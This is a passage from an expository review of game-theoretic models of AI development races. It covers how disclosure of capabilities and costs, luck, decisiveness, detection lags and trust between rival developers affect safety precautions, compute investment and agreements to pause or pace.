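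Disclosure therefore makes rivals compete harder if they turn out to be close, but makes the leader compete less if they turn out to be far apart. The follower in this example takes fewer precautions than evenly matched rivals do, but it seldom wins. Participants who fell behind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also took fewer precautions.

Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness ($m$). Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risks for $\mu = 1.44$ and enmity of 0.9. When $m$ is close to 0, nobody takes any risk, whatever they know. As $m$ rises, the race is at first most dangerous when capabilities are private. Above $m = 6$, it is most dangerous when they are public. When luck plays no part, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49% at these values of $\mu$ and enmity, whether capabilities are private or public. At every level of decisiveness,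 the race is no more dangerous when developers know nobody's capability than when they know only their own.

Luck reduces risk more when capabilities are public, because the dangerous races are then near ties. A little luck greatly changes who is likely to win a near tie, and both developers respond by raising their safety quickly. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak developers that hope their rival is weak too. Scores are usually further apart in those races, so luck has less effect on who is likely to win, and developers are slower to stop cutting corners.

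Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing developer might run dangerous tests, for example. When the loser's precautions count too, each developer bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes less care. At full enmity, if neither developer knows its own or its rival's capability, counting both developers' precautions equally can halve the safety they choose. Dropping the assumption made the race more dangerous whatever the developers knew, but it was luck that reversed the 2013 result.

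### Whether an AI race is decisive

These results make the right policy depend on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected decisiveness to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier AI has elements of both. The steady improvement with training time that Amodei described suggests a decisive race, in which the developer with more compute can be fairly sure of staying ahead. A new training method that any developer might discover first would make the race less decisive.

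In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues leaned towards low decisiveness, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. They also warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous. Their view of decisiveness is harder to defend now. Fudenberg and Koh recount that by September 2026 the heads of several American developers had backed pacing, which would make little sense if they thought the danger was decades off.

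In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading AI developers regularly published their capability results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict for close rivals. They took this as a sign that even moderate uncertainty discourages a race to the bottom. It could also mean that enmity was low, or that rivals could not tell from the published results how close they were.

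The historical examples come from weapons and space programmes. In two of them, the countries knew roughly where they stood. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was behind but close, so it hurried its own delayed project and put a satellite into orbit four months later. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were and chose not to race.

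In the other two, capabilities were secret. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, assembled its first bomb in 1979 and set off no race. Soviet leaders boasted of long-range missiles they did not have. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

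All four examples fit the predictions, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the countries differed in many ways besides what they knew. The missile race is also an awkward example of private information. Developers in the model may be unsure about a rival, but their beliefs are right on average, whereas the Americans had been misled.

The atomic bomb illustrates rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose steeply. In 1945 the American project went ahead with its first test, although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war, so greater enmity could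 explain the same change.

In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues cautioned readers against relying too much on any one model, including their own, and urged them to test its assumptions against real races.

### Assumptions that both models share

Both models are one-shot, so developers cannot observe and coordinate with rivals over time, a point Fudenberg and Koh make about the 2013 model. In a longer race, a developer can slow down on condition that its rival does too, but it needs information to check that the rival has done so. For this reason, hiding internal capabilities makes restraint harder in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Time can also change the effect of the gap. In a dynamic model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, which Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high.

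Information can help with agreements, which developers in the one-shot models cannot make. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement to the 2013 model. Before the race, every developer pledges to give a share of its profits to good causes if it wins. This makes winning worth less compared with losing, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

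Suppose the two developers in the earlier example, with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, each value a dollar given away at 60% of a dollar kept. If both pledge 53% of the prize, the leader can be totally safe, and its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.79 while the follower's rises from 0.3 to 0.55. They need to know the gap to arrive at 53%. If they sign before they know it, only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees total safety. Bova and colleagues found that developers are often more willing to sign once they know each other's capabilities, though not always when enmity is high. In a different kind of bargain, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) found that when the rewards of leading are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

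Neither model lets a developer drop out of the race, whereas in some of the patent races a follower dropped out when it could see it was behind. Developers also don't choose what to reveal. The modeller decides what they know, and the information they receive is free and accurate. Neither model addresses whether a real developer would disclose its capability truthfully when rivals will act on what it says.

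Developers that cannot see a rival's capability are still assumed to know the probability of each value it might take, as well as the enmity and decisiveness of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested relaxing the assumption that developers know the decisiveness. A state that thinks luck matters a lot might still cut corners if it believes its rival disagrees.

Mistaken beliefs about capability could be just as important. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In the 2013 model with two developers, full enmity and $\mu$ of 2, secrecy is safer than openness, with a risk of 33% against 42%. But if both developers wrongly believe that capabilities cluster near the top of the range, with probability density proportional to the square of capability, they expect a rival's capability to average 1.5 instead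 of 1. Each then chooses half as much safety, and the risk under secrecy doubles to 67%. Telling both developers the truth would then make the race safer.

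## Investment when each developer knows only its own costs

Developers that don't know each other's costs may build too much compute between them, or too little. In an example with invented numbers, two developers each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a large cluster. The prize is a market worth 10, which they split if both build. A cluster costs each developer either 3 or 7, with equal probability and independently of what the other pays. A developer's profit is then:

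| Its cost | It builds alone | Both build | It stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

A low-cost developer makes money either way, so it always builds. A high-cost developer makes money only if its rival stays out.

Suppose first that both developers know both costs. Two low-cost developers both build and earn 2 each. A high-cost developer stays out against a low-cost rival, which earns 7. Two high-cost developers have three Nash equilibria. In two of these, one developer builds and the other stays out, and nothing in the game determines which is which. In the third, each builds with the probability $b$ that leaves the other indifferent:

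$$3(1-b) - 2b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = 0.6$$

Now suppose that each developer knows only its own cost. Half the time, a high-cost developer faces a low-cost rival, which certainly builds. Otherwise it faces a high-cost rival, which builds with probability $h$. It is still indifferent only if the overall chance that its rival builds is 0.6:

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 h = 0.6, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = 0.2$$

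(There are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one developer builds whatever its cost and the other builds only if its cost is low.)

Two kinds of mistake follow. A high-cost developer sometimes builds against a low-cost one, which loses it 2 and cuts its rival's profit from 7 to 2. And two high-cost developers both stay out 64% of the time, although either could have earned 3 by building alone. Over all the possible combinations of costs, the chances are:

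| | A high-cost developer builds and has to split the market | Nobody builds |
|---|---|---|
| Costs known, high-cost pair settles who builds | 0% | 0% |
| Costs known, high-cost pair randomises | 9% | 4% |
| Costs private | 11% | 16% |

Knowing the costs does not prevent every mistake, because two high-cost developers must still settle which of them builds.

The figure of 0.2 depends on what the developers believe. If both put the chance that a rival has low costs at $\lambda$, a high-cost developer builds with probability

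$$h = \frac{0.6-\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

This falls from 0.6 at $\lambda = 0$ to 0 at $\lambda = 0.6$. Above that, a high-cost developer never builds, because low-cost rivals alone are common enough that building would lose money on average.

A developer therefore gains if its rival thinks the developer's costs are low. Suppose the rival is convinced, and so builds only if its own costs are low. A low-cost developer then expects to earn 4.5 instead of 4. A high-cost developer can now build too, and expects to earn 0.5 instead of nothing. Both gain 0.5, so a high-cost developer has just as much reason to claim low costs. The claim should not persuade anyone unless it comes with proof, or with spending that a high-cost developer could not afford.

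### Spending in contests with private costs

Developers usually decide how much to spend, not just whether to. Economists call it a *contest* when everyone pays for their own effort and only the winner gets the prize. In a *lottery contest*, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute. If developer $i$ buys $x_i$ units at $c_i$ each and its rival buys $x_j$, its expected profit from a prize $V$ is

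$$V\,\frac{x_i}{x_i+x_j} - c_i x_i$$

and its best response to a rival whose purchases it can predict is

$$x_i = \sqrt{\frac{V x_j}{c_i}} - x_j$$

A developer's incentive to invest is largest when its rival invests exactly as much as it does. Against a much weaker rival, it can save money and still expect to win. Against a much stronger one, it accepts a lower chance of winning because a higher one would be too expensive.

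A developer that doesn't know its rival's costs has to choose one level of investment for every rival it might face. *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information* (Wasser, 2010) shows that, with two players, it never invests more than it would against a rival it knew had the same costs. But it may invest more than it would against a rival it knew had much lower or higher costs, so private information can raise or lower total investment.

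Wasser found that when costs are either low or high, private information lowers average effort if low costs are more likely and raises it if high costs are more likely. For instance, if high-cost developers pay three times as much per unit of compute as low-cost ones, private information lowers average compute purchases by about 2.5% when 80% of developers have low costs, and raises them by about 2.5% when only 20% do. When low costs are common, a high-cost developer expects its rival to outspend it, so it buys little, even if its rival also has high costs. Low-cost developers can then buy slightly less too.

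The effect is even smaller in some of Wasser's other calculations. With two players and costs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, average effort is 0.2622 if costs are private and 0.2616 if everyone knows them. With five players the difference grows to about 5%, but adding more luck reverses it. Ryvkin (2010), in *Contests with private costs*, also found that the two-player pattern does not fully hold in larger contests. High-cost players still bid less when costs are private, but players with fairly low costs may bid more or less.

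Developers who know less about costs can buy less compute yet spend more money. In Wasser's five-player example without extra luck, players put in the least effort but spend the most when they don't know even their own costs. Their total spending is then 80% of the prize, compared with 72% when each knows only its own costs and 65% when everyone knows everyone's. Better-informed players buy more of their effort when their costs are low.

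### Contests that the biggest spender always wins

In an *all-pay auction*, the developer that buys the most compute wins for certain. Each developer has a limit $s = V/c$, the number of units at which it would only break even if it won. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2010), in *Information sharing in contests*, analysed two companies of this kind. If each knows only its own limit, and $F$ is the probability distribution from which both limits come, a company buys

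$$x(s) = \int_{s_l}^{s} t\,dF(t)$$

where $s_l$ is the lowest possible limit. If all limits from 0 to 10 are equally likely, this equals $s^2/20$. A company with a limit of 10 buys 5 units, and one with a limit of 5 (and so twice the costs) buys only 1.25. Beliefs about rivals enter through $F$: a company needs to outbid only those weaker than itself, so it spends more if it thinks that there are strong rivals just below it.

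If both companies know both limits, each has to randomise, because the other could narrowly outbid any predictable amount. Suppose the limits are 10 and 6. The weaker company stays out 40% of the time and otherwise buys between 0 and 6 units, with every amount equally likely. The stronger company always chooses from that range in the same way. The weaker company's expected profit is zero, and the stronger company's is 4, the difference between the limits.

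Averaged over all the possible limits, profits are the same whether or not the companies know each other's costs. Total spending in money is also the same, since one company always wins the prize. But the companies get more compute for that money when costs are private, because the lower-cost company always buys more. When costs are known, both randomise and the higher-cost company sometimes wins. In the example with limits from 0 to 10, each company buys 1.67 units of compute on average if costs are private and 1.39 if they are known.

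An industry-wide agreement to share cost information would therefore leave expected profits unchanged and reduce compute purchases by a sixth. Kovenock and colleagues thought authorities should ban such agreements where research effort benefits the rest of society. If a faster AI race endangers everyone else, the same reasoning supports allowing them.

However, no company would reveal its costs unilaterally. If a company with a limit of 10 reveals that limit, rivals with limits below about 3.7 give up, but those with limits above about 4.9 buy more than they otherwise would, because they know how much it takes to win. The company's expected profit falls from the value of 5 units to that of 3.7. Kovenock and colleagues showed that keeping quiet is better whatever the rival does, except that when there are only two possible types, revealing sometimes does no harm.

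Sharing information has the opposite effect on effort when the companies are unsure what the prize is worth, and it is worth the same to both. If they pool what they know, neither has an advantage, and they compete away the prize's whole value. They would refuse even an industry-wide agreement to share.

The effect of private costs on investment may also depend on whether a leader's research helps or hinders its rivals. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) models two companies in a research race. Under strong patent protection, extra spending by the company investing more makes its rival's spending less effective. Wider variation in private costs then reduces average effort, and companies with very high costs may drop out. If discoveries leak through imitation or staff who change jobs, the leader's spending makes its rival's more effective, and wider variation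 in costs raises average effort.

Their rule depends on the formula they chose for the chance of winning. In a lottery contest, the leader's spending always makes the follower's spending less effective, so the rule would predict the most effort when players don't know anyone's costs, including their own. But Wasser found the least effort in that case, at least when all players have the same expected costs.

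### When companies gain by committing to share

The two developers in the cluster example would do better if they committed, before learning their costs, to reveal them. If costs stay private, each expects to earn 2. If both reveal their costs, each expects 2.25, even if high-cost pairs randomise. If only one reveals its costs, it also expects 2.25, because a high-cost rival stays out when it sees that the developer's costs are low. The silent rival expects only 1.5. Revealing is therefore better whatever the other developer does, which is the reverse of the result for all-pay auctions.

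Economists studied such commitments in the 1980s for *oligopolies*, markets with only a few sellers. Suppose two companies make the same product, each at a cost of 3 or 7 per unit with equal probability, and the market price is 20 minus their combined output. If each company knows only its own cost, a low-cost company makes 6 units and a high-cost one makes 4, whatever the rival's cost. If both costs are known to both companies, a low-cost company with a high-cost rival makes 7 units and the rival makes 3. Two low-cost companies make about 5.7 units each, and two high-cost ones make about 4.3 each.

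Each company's expected profit is 26 if neither shares its costs and 27.2 if both do. If only one shares, it expects 26.8 and its silent rival 26.4. A company that reveals its costs therefore gains whatever its rival does. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, proved this for two companies that compete in quantities, and Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, found complete revelation to be the only equilibrium with several. (Economists call quantity competition *Cournot* and price competition *Bertrand*.)

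When a company reveals its costs, its rival produces less if those costs are low and more if they are high. The company sells more units at a bigger margin when its costs are low, so it gains more from the rival's cuts than it loses from the rival's expansion. Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, found that sharing also moves production towards the lower-cost companies, which raises total welfare. Consumers lose because total output varies less, and they gain more when output is unusually high than they lose when it is low by the same amount.

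When companies compete on price, a company that learns its rival has low costs cuts its own price, just when the rival would have earned the most from each sale. Gal-Or found that two companies in this position do better to conceal their costs. Raith (1996) built a general model of information sharing and argued that this result did not extend to larger markets. Hornig and Stadler, in *No Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, traced that conclusion to an error and showed that concealment is best with any number of companies.

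The answers switch when the uncertainty concerns demand. A rival that learns that demand is strong will expand if it competes in quantities, which hurts the company that told it. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found no sharing to be the only equilibrium in that case. If the companies compete in prices, the same news leads the rival to charge more, which helps. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, worked out both cases for two companies. For products that customers can substitute for each other, a company's best policy is:

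| What is uncertain | Companies choose quantities | Companies choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's own costs | Share | Conceal |
| Demand, common to all | Conceal | Share |

Vives found that the answers about demand reverse if the products are complements, which customers buy together.

Raith's model explains much of this pattern by what a rival learns about its own profits from shared information. A rival that receives news about demand learns about its own market as well as its competitor. It can also learn about its own costs from news about a competitor's costs. If two developers plan to buy the same chips and neither is sure of the future price, one developer's forecast is useful to the other, and sharing it in a quantity game can backfire just as sharing news about demand can. If each developer already knows exactly what it will pay, news about the other's costs informs it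 only about its rival, even if their costs tend to move together.

A company may also agree to share only if its rivals do. This makes little difference to costs in a quantity game, where companies would share anyway, but it can make sharing news about demand worthwhile. In their survey *Information sharing in oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri give the condition for $n$ companies that compete in quantities:

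$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} < \frac{2}{n+1}$$

The ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ measures how similar the products are, with 1 meaning identical. The limit is two thirds for two companies and one third for five. Kirby (1988) found that steep increases in production costs as output grows have the same effect as more varied products, because they also stop companies from responding too strongly to good news.

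### How well these cases fit compute

Buying compute looks most like the choice of quantity in models with private costs. A developer pays for chips and data centres before it can sell what they produce, and the size of its cluster then limits both its research and its sales. If developers competed only in this way, they would gain from committing to reveal their compute costs.

Developers also compete on price. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, two competing developers choose their capabilities first and then their prices. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), AI providers compete on prices and research spending at the same time, within the capacity of their clusters. A developer with spare capacity might cut its prices to win users. It would then have reason to hide how cheaply it can run its models, though it might still want to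 reveal what it pays to build clusters.

If the first developer to reach some capability takes most of the market, the all-pay auction may be a better guide than either oligopoly model, and in it developers have reason to keep their costs secret. Which model fits best therefore depends largely on how the winner and the others would divide the market, which nobody knows yet.

Developers are also unsure about demand. Amodei's warning about wrong growth forecasts was about future revenue. A developer that fully explained its spending would probably reveal both its costs and its view of the market. In a quantity game, revealing its costs would help it, but revealing its view of the market would hurt it. Costs may also matter less than demand. In *Power Couple?*, when the potential market is large, it influences developers' choice of capabilities much more than the supply of renewable power does.

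Even if sharing cost information would be profitable on average, actual developers already know much about their own costs, and one with high costs would rather not join an agreement that it would have welcomed before learning them. Rivals also might not believe what it said. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) studies two companies that cannot prove their costs to each other. Under some conditions, they cannot convey any information by talking directly, but they may still be able to communicate through a third party.

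## Races in which a rival's moves are seen late

A developer that stops racing gains little unless its rivals find out and stop too. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out how quickly rivals must find out, and how much developers must trust each other, before anyone will stop. In their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), developers can slow down and speed up again, and each sees its rival's newest models only once they are released.

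### Why a visible race has a ceiling

In *Racing to Ruin*, two developers advance at the same speed until each stops, after which it cannot restart. Each earns profit at a rate that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. While either is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both developers' profits. The probability of disaster per unit of time, the *hazard*, depends only on the leader's capability and never falls as that capability grows. Once both have stopped, the risk of disaster ends and they keep earning profits from the capabilities they have reached.

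Suppose one developer has stopped, and its rival, at the same capability level, is deciding whether to continue alone. Advancing a little further would raise all the rival's future profits by some percentage but also put all of them at risk. The rival should stop once the hazard is at least as large as the growth rate of its profits. The ceiling is the lowest capability at which this is true.

If both developers are still racing when they reach the ceiling, either can end the race by stopping. The other sees this at once and stops too, because it has nothing to gain by going on alone. The developer that stopped first could not have done better by continuing, since further progress would not have been worth the risk even against a rival that stood still, and a rival that keeps advancing also cuts into its profits. The leader therefore never passes the ceiling in equilibrium. Fudenberg and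 Koh extend the argument to any number of developers, but it requires common knowledge that all of them are rational, because a developer stops only if it can predict how the others will react.

Competition can still raise capability a great deal. In one example, each developer earns a share of a prize that grows with its own progress, at a rate of 30% per unit of capability. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 40% per unit. If the developers always split the prize equally, the ceiling is 1.0 units of capability. If a one-unit lead gives the leader 73% of the prize, the ceiling is 3.5. A developer whose rival made no progress would stop at 1.9, and in every equilibrium the leader ends up between 1.9 and 3.5.

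### How fast the news has to travel

Now suppose developers learn of a stop only after a random lag. A developer whose rival has stopped hears about it with probability $\omega$ per unit of time, so the average detection lag is $1/\omega$. The news is always true, but it does not include when the rival stopped. A developer that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

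In the main example, developer $i$ earns $e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$ per unit of time, so its own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$ and its rival's progress lowers it at rate $\beta$. Both developers discount future money at rate $r$. The hazard is a constant $\lambda > \alpha$, so the developers have already reached the ceiling and would both stop immediately if they could see each other.

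If both race forever, their profits grow at rate $\alpha-\beta$, while discounting and the hazard reduce the value of those profits at rate $r+\lambda$. As a multiple of current profit, racing is worth

$$V_{race} = \frac{1}{r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta}$$

If one developer stops and the other races on until it hears, the first developer's profit shrinks at rate $\beta$ and the hazard continues. At rate $\omega$ the news arrives and the rival stops. Whatever profit is left then becomes permanent and is worth $1/r$ times its level at that moment. Stopping is therefore worth

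$$V_{stop} = \frac{1+\omega/r}{r+\lambda+\beta+\omega}$$

Setting the two equal gives the threshold detection rate:

$$\bar\omega = \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}$$

With Fudenberg and Koh's numbers ($r=0.1$, $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$), the threshold is 1/15, or an average lag of 15 units of time. (These numbers do not meet the paper's condition that $r$ exceed $\alpha-\beta$, but the values above are finite without it.) A joint stop is worth 10 and racing forever only 1.18. At the threshold, a developer that stops alone also expects 1.18, despite a 15 in 16 chance that disaster strikes before its rival finds out. The joint stop is worth so much more than the race that even a small chance of reaching it makes up for the lost profit.

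When news travels more slowly than this threshold, there is an equilibrium in which both developers race until the disaster. Each expects the other to continue until it learns that its rival has stopped, so neither gains by stopping. There is also an equilibrium in which both stop today because each expects the other to. When news travels faster than the threshold, a developer would stop even if it expected its rival to keep racing until it learned of the stop, so every equilibrium in this example ends with both stopping.

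The tolerable lag is shorter when developers are more impatient. Raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the longest tolerable average lag from 15 to 3. The tolerable lag is longer when the technology is more dangerous, and doubling the hazard raises the limit from 15 to 35. This is because a developer that stops faces the hazard only until its rival hears, while one that keeps racing faces it for as long as it races.

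Even when developers learn of each other's moves quickly, each would prefer the other to stop first, because the one that continues until it hears that its rival has stopped gains a small lead. Economists use the term *war of attrition* for a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. This one is short because, with an average lag of 0.1, a developer gains only 0.63 by stopping second rather than first but loses 7.5 for each unit of time that both keep racing. Under some further conditions on profits and risk, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks to zero roughly in proportion to the lag.

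### When a rival might never stop

The threshold applies when both developers are rational and both know it. Fudenberg and Koh also allow for a "crazy type" of developer that never stops. Each developer thinks its rival is rational with probability $p$, and trust is defined as the odds of this, $p/(1-p)$. Stopping against a crazy rival only brings a loss, because the rival will continue until the disaster.

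Rational developers can stop in two ways. One can stop first and rely on the news reaching its rival, or both can stop on a date that each expects the other to choose, such as today, without waiting for news. When news is fairly slow, stopping together requires less trust than stopping first. This creates three zones of trust. In the lowest, neither way works, in the middle one, only stopping together works, and in the highest, both work.

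With an average lag of 4 and the same numbers as before, the zone of low trust covers probabilities below 7%. In every equilibrium there, neither developer ever stops, even if both happen to be rational. Between 7% and 30%, trust is in the middle zone. Stopping together today is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, because neither will go first. Above 30%, a rational developer would stop first if it expected its rival to wait for news indefinitely, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Some danger remains, because two rational developers may each hold out in the hope that the other will give in. The probability that neither ever stops is at most

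$$\left(\frac{\bar\ell}{\ell}\right)^2$$

where $\ell$ is the trust odds and $\bar\ell$ is the odds at which the high zone begins. At twice those odds, it is at most 25%.

Doubt about whether a rival is rational also lowers the limit on how long the average lag can be if racing forever is to be ruled out. If each developer gives the other an even chance of being rational, the average lag must be below 7.1, instead of 15.

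Faster detection makes it more attractive to stop first, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also makes it more attractive to cheat on a joint stop by racing on until the news confirms that the rival has stopped. If both developers wait for confirmation, neither stops. At trust odds of 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%, the options are worth:

| Detection rate (average lag) | Stop together | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race forever |
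|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3.3) | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 (1.0) | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 5 (0.2) | 1.51 | 1.83 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

The columns for stopping together and for waiting assume that a rational rival stops today, while those for stopping first and for racing assume that it races until it hears of a stop.

Cooperation is possible only when the detection rate is below about 0.43 (an average lag of 2.3) or above about 1.79 (a lag of 0.56). At a rate of 0.3, waiting for confirmation is too dangerous, so both developers can stop together. At a rate of 1, waiting is better than stopping together, but news arrives too slowly to make stopping first better than racing, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. At a rate of 5, a developer would rather stop first than race forever.

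It returns in a different form, in which one developer stops and the other follows, but it is far from guaranteed. At a detection rate of 1.79, the upper limit on the probability that two rational developers race forever is still 100%. The limit falls to 50% at a rate of 5, and to 30% if they detect a stop instantly.

With these numbers the reversal hardly matters, because it occurs only when each developer thinks its rival is between 7% and 12% likely to be rational. At 8%, the chance that both are rational is less than 1%, so disaster is almost certain however quickly they see each other's moves. But a joint stop is unusually valuable in this example. If the discount rate is 0.3 and the hazard 0.6, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unchanged, the reversal occurs at probabilities between 57% and 70%. At a probability of two-thirds, cooperation becomes impossible when the average lag falls below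 1.7 and possible again when it falls below 1.3. Developers with moderate trust in each other could therefore be worse off after a modest improvement in monitoring.

### When developers can change speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, which is slower than the racing speed. Pacing means advancing capability at speed $g$. There is a hazard when, and only when, the leader's capability is above the level that safety research has reached. This hazard continues during a pause, because models that already exist remain dangerous.

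Profits depend on both capabilities as before. When both developers race, their profits grow faster than when both pace, by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ per unit of time. If the hazard is smaller than this, racing together is worth more to them than pacing together, and no agreement to pace can last. A developer that races alone gains more, $(1-g)\alpha$ per unit of time, because its rival's progress doesn't cut into its profits any faster than before. When the hazard lies between these two values, both pacing and racing are equilibria if developers can see each other's capabilities. (If the hazard rises with distance above safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth the same.)

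In the intermediate case, a leader's decision depends on what it expects the follower to do, even when the technology is equally dangerous. In one example, the leader's capability is 0.2, exactly at the safety level, and the follower's is 0.1. If the leader expects the follower to catch up and then pace, the leader slows down and lets it catch up. If the leader expects the follower to race forever, it races immediately, because racing is worth 0.345 times its initial profit flow and slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.340 times.

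When Fudenberg and Koh add the deployment lag, a model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only $L$ units of time after the developer has built it. Proposition 4 of the paper gives three cases for two developers that have been pacing so far:

| Effective hazard | Can pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Not at any lag |
| At least $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, and the hazard never reaches $(1-g)\alpha$ | Only if $L$ is no longer than a maximum $L^*$ |
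| At least $(1-g)\alpha$ | At every lag |

When the effective hazard is at least $(1-g)\alpha$, a developer does best by pacing against a pacing rival even if that rival would never respond to cheating, so it doesn't matter how late the rival finds out. In the middle case, only the threat of a race keeps a developer from cheating. Each developer paces until it sees something inconsistent with the other pacing, then races forever. The table doesn't cover the case where the effective hazard is below $(1-g)\alpha$ but the hazard eventually reaches that value as capability moves further ahead of safety.

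An example with invented numbers illustrates the maximum lag. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 a year, $\beta$ is 0.4, the discount rate is 0.2, $g$ is one half, and the hazard is 0.1 a year at any capability above the safety level. If both developers pace, their profits grow at 5% a year, and the discounted value of those profits is $1/0.15$, or 6.67, years of current profit.

Suppose one developer secretly starts to race. Its rival notices only when the first faster model comes out, and the rival's own faster models take another $L$ years to reach the market. During those $L$ years, the cheating developer's profit grows at 30% a year, which exactly offsets the discount rate and the hazard, so each year is worth one year of current profit. After that both developers race, and the rest of the future is worth another 5 years of current profit. Cheating is worth $5 + L$, so pacing can last only if $L$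 is at most 1.67 years, or about 20 months.

The maximum lag is the time a developer would need to build a lead large enough to make up for the race that follows. The rival cannot close this lead by responding, because both then move at the same speed. The maximum lag rises to 3.6 years if the hazard is 15% a year, and to 6.9 years if it is 20%. Developers can pace at any lag if the hazard is 25% or more, and cannot pace at all if it is below 5%.

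It is also an equilibrium at every lag for both developers to race. If a rival is certain to race, a developer that is level with it can't reduce the hazard by slowing down, because the rival's models will determine the hazard anyway. Short lags make pacing possible, but each developer will pace only if it expects the other to do the same.

The two papers also differ in the evidence that developers need. In *Racing to Ruin*, a developer waits for evidence that its rival has stopped, and hearing nothing does not reassure it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a pacing developer keeps pacing unless it sees evidence that its rival has sped up. Monitoring only has to catch violations once developers are pacing, but to end a race already under way, it has to provide convincing evidence that a rival has stopped, which is probably harder when the rival could be training models in secret.

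### When hiding progress delays the finish

Secrecy has a different effect when a race ends with a prize for whoever moves first. In the model by Hopenhayn and Squintani, two companies pay for research, and discoveries that arrive at random make each company's innovation more valuable. The race ends when one company patents, and that company earns more than the other. There is no shared disaster. Neither company sees the other's discoveries.

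Each company patents once its innovation is worth more than a certain threshold, and this threshold falls over time. At the start, neither is likely to have found much, so both can wait until they have something valuable. Later, a rival that still hasn't patented is probably close to its own threshold, and one more discovery might be enough to make it patent, so a company will patent a less valuable innovation than it would have earlier.

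If the companies could see each other's progress, they would patent sooner on average. A company whose rival was getting close would patent first, the rival would foresee this and patent earlier still, and so on, until they were patenting innovations of little value. Secrecy weakens this reasoning because a company doesn't know how close its rival is. When the losing company's payoff does not depend on what the winner patents, secrecy also brings both companies closer to the timing that would maximise their joint profits, although they still patent too early.

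Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that this could help explain why patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s, as industrial espionage spread. They also point out that mechanical and chemical companies, whose researchers have a good idea of what their competitors might achieve, take out more patents, with fewer citations each, than computer and communications companies. This is weak evidence, since the law also became more favourable to patents in the 1980s and the industries differ in many other ways.

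In their model, each company fears its rival's move. Hiding progress makes that move seem less imminent, so both companies wait longer. In *Racing to Ruin*, each developer hopes its rival will stop and will copy it if it does, so hiding a stop keeps both racing. For AI, their result suggests that developers who can't see each other's progress may hold a powerful system back longer before release, which would leave more time for testing. This agrees with Tan's remark that monitoring could increase the pressure to preempt when a rival is close to the finish.

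In *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012), two potential competitors arrive at random and secret times, and each learns that the other exists only when the other moves. Private information again tends to make competition less wasteful.

The result changes if the move itself is secret. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, studies two players who can research whether a risky project will be profitable before they launch it. The first to launch earns more, and neither sees the other's findings or launch. A player might already have lost without knowing it, so it has a stronger reason to hurry and tends to do less research before acting. If both players start out fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which they decide immediately without any research, even if research is free. Developers who could secretly use powerful systems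 internally might be closer to this case than to a patent race.

### More developers, disputed hazards and false reports

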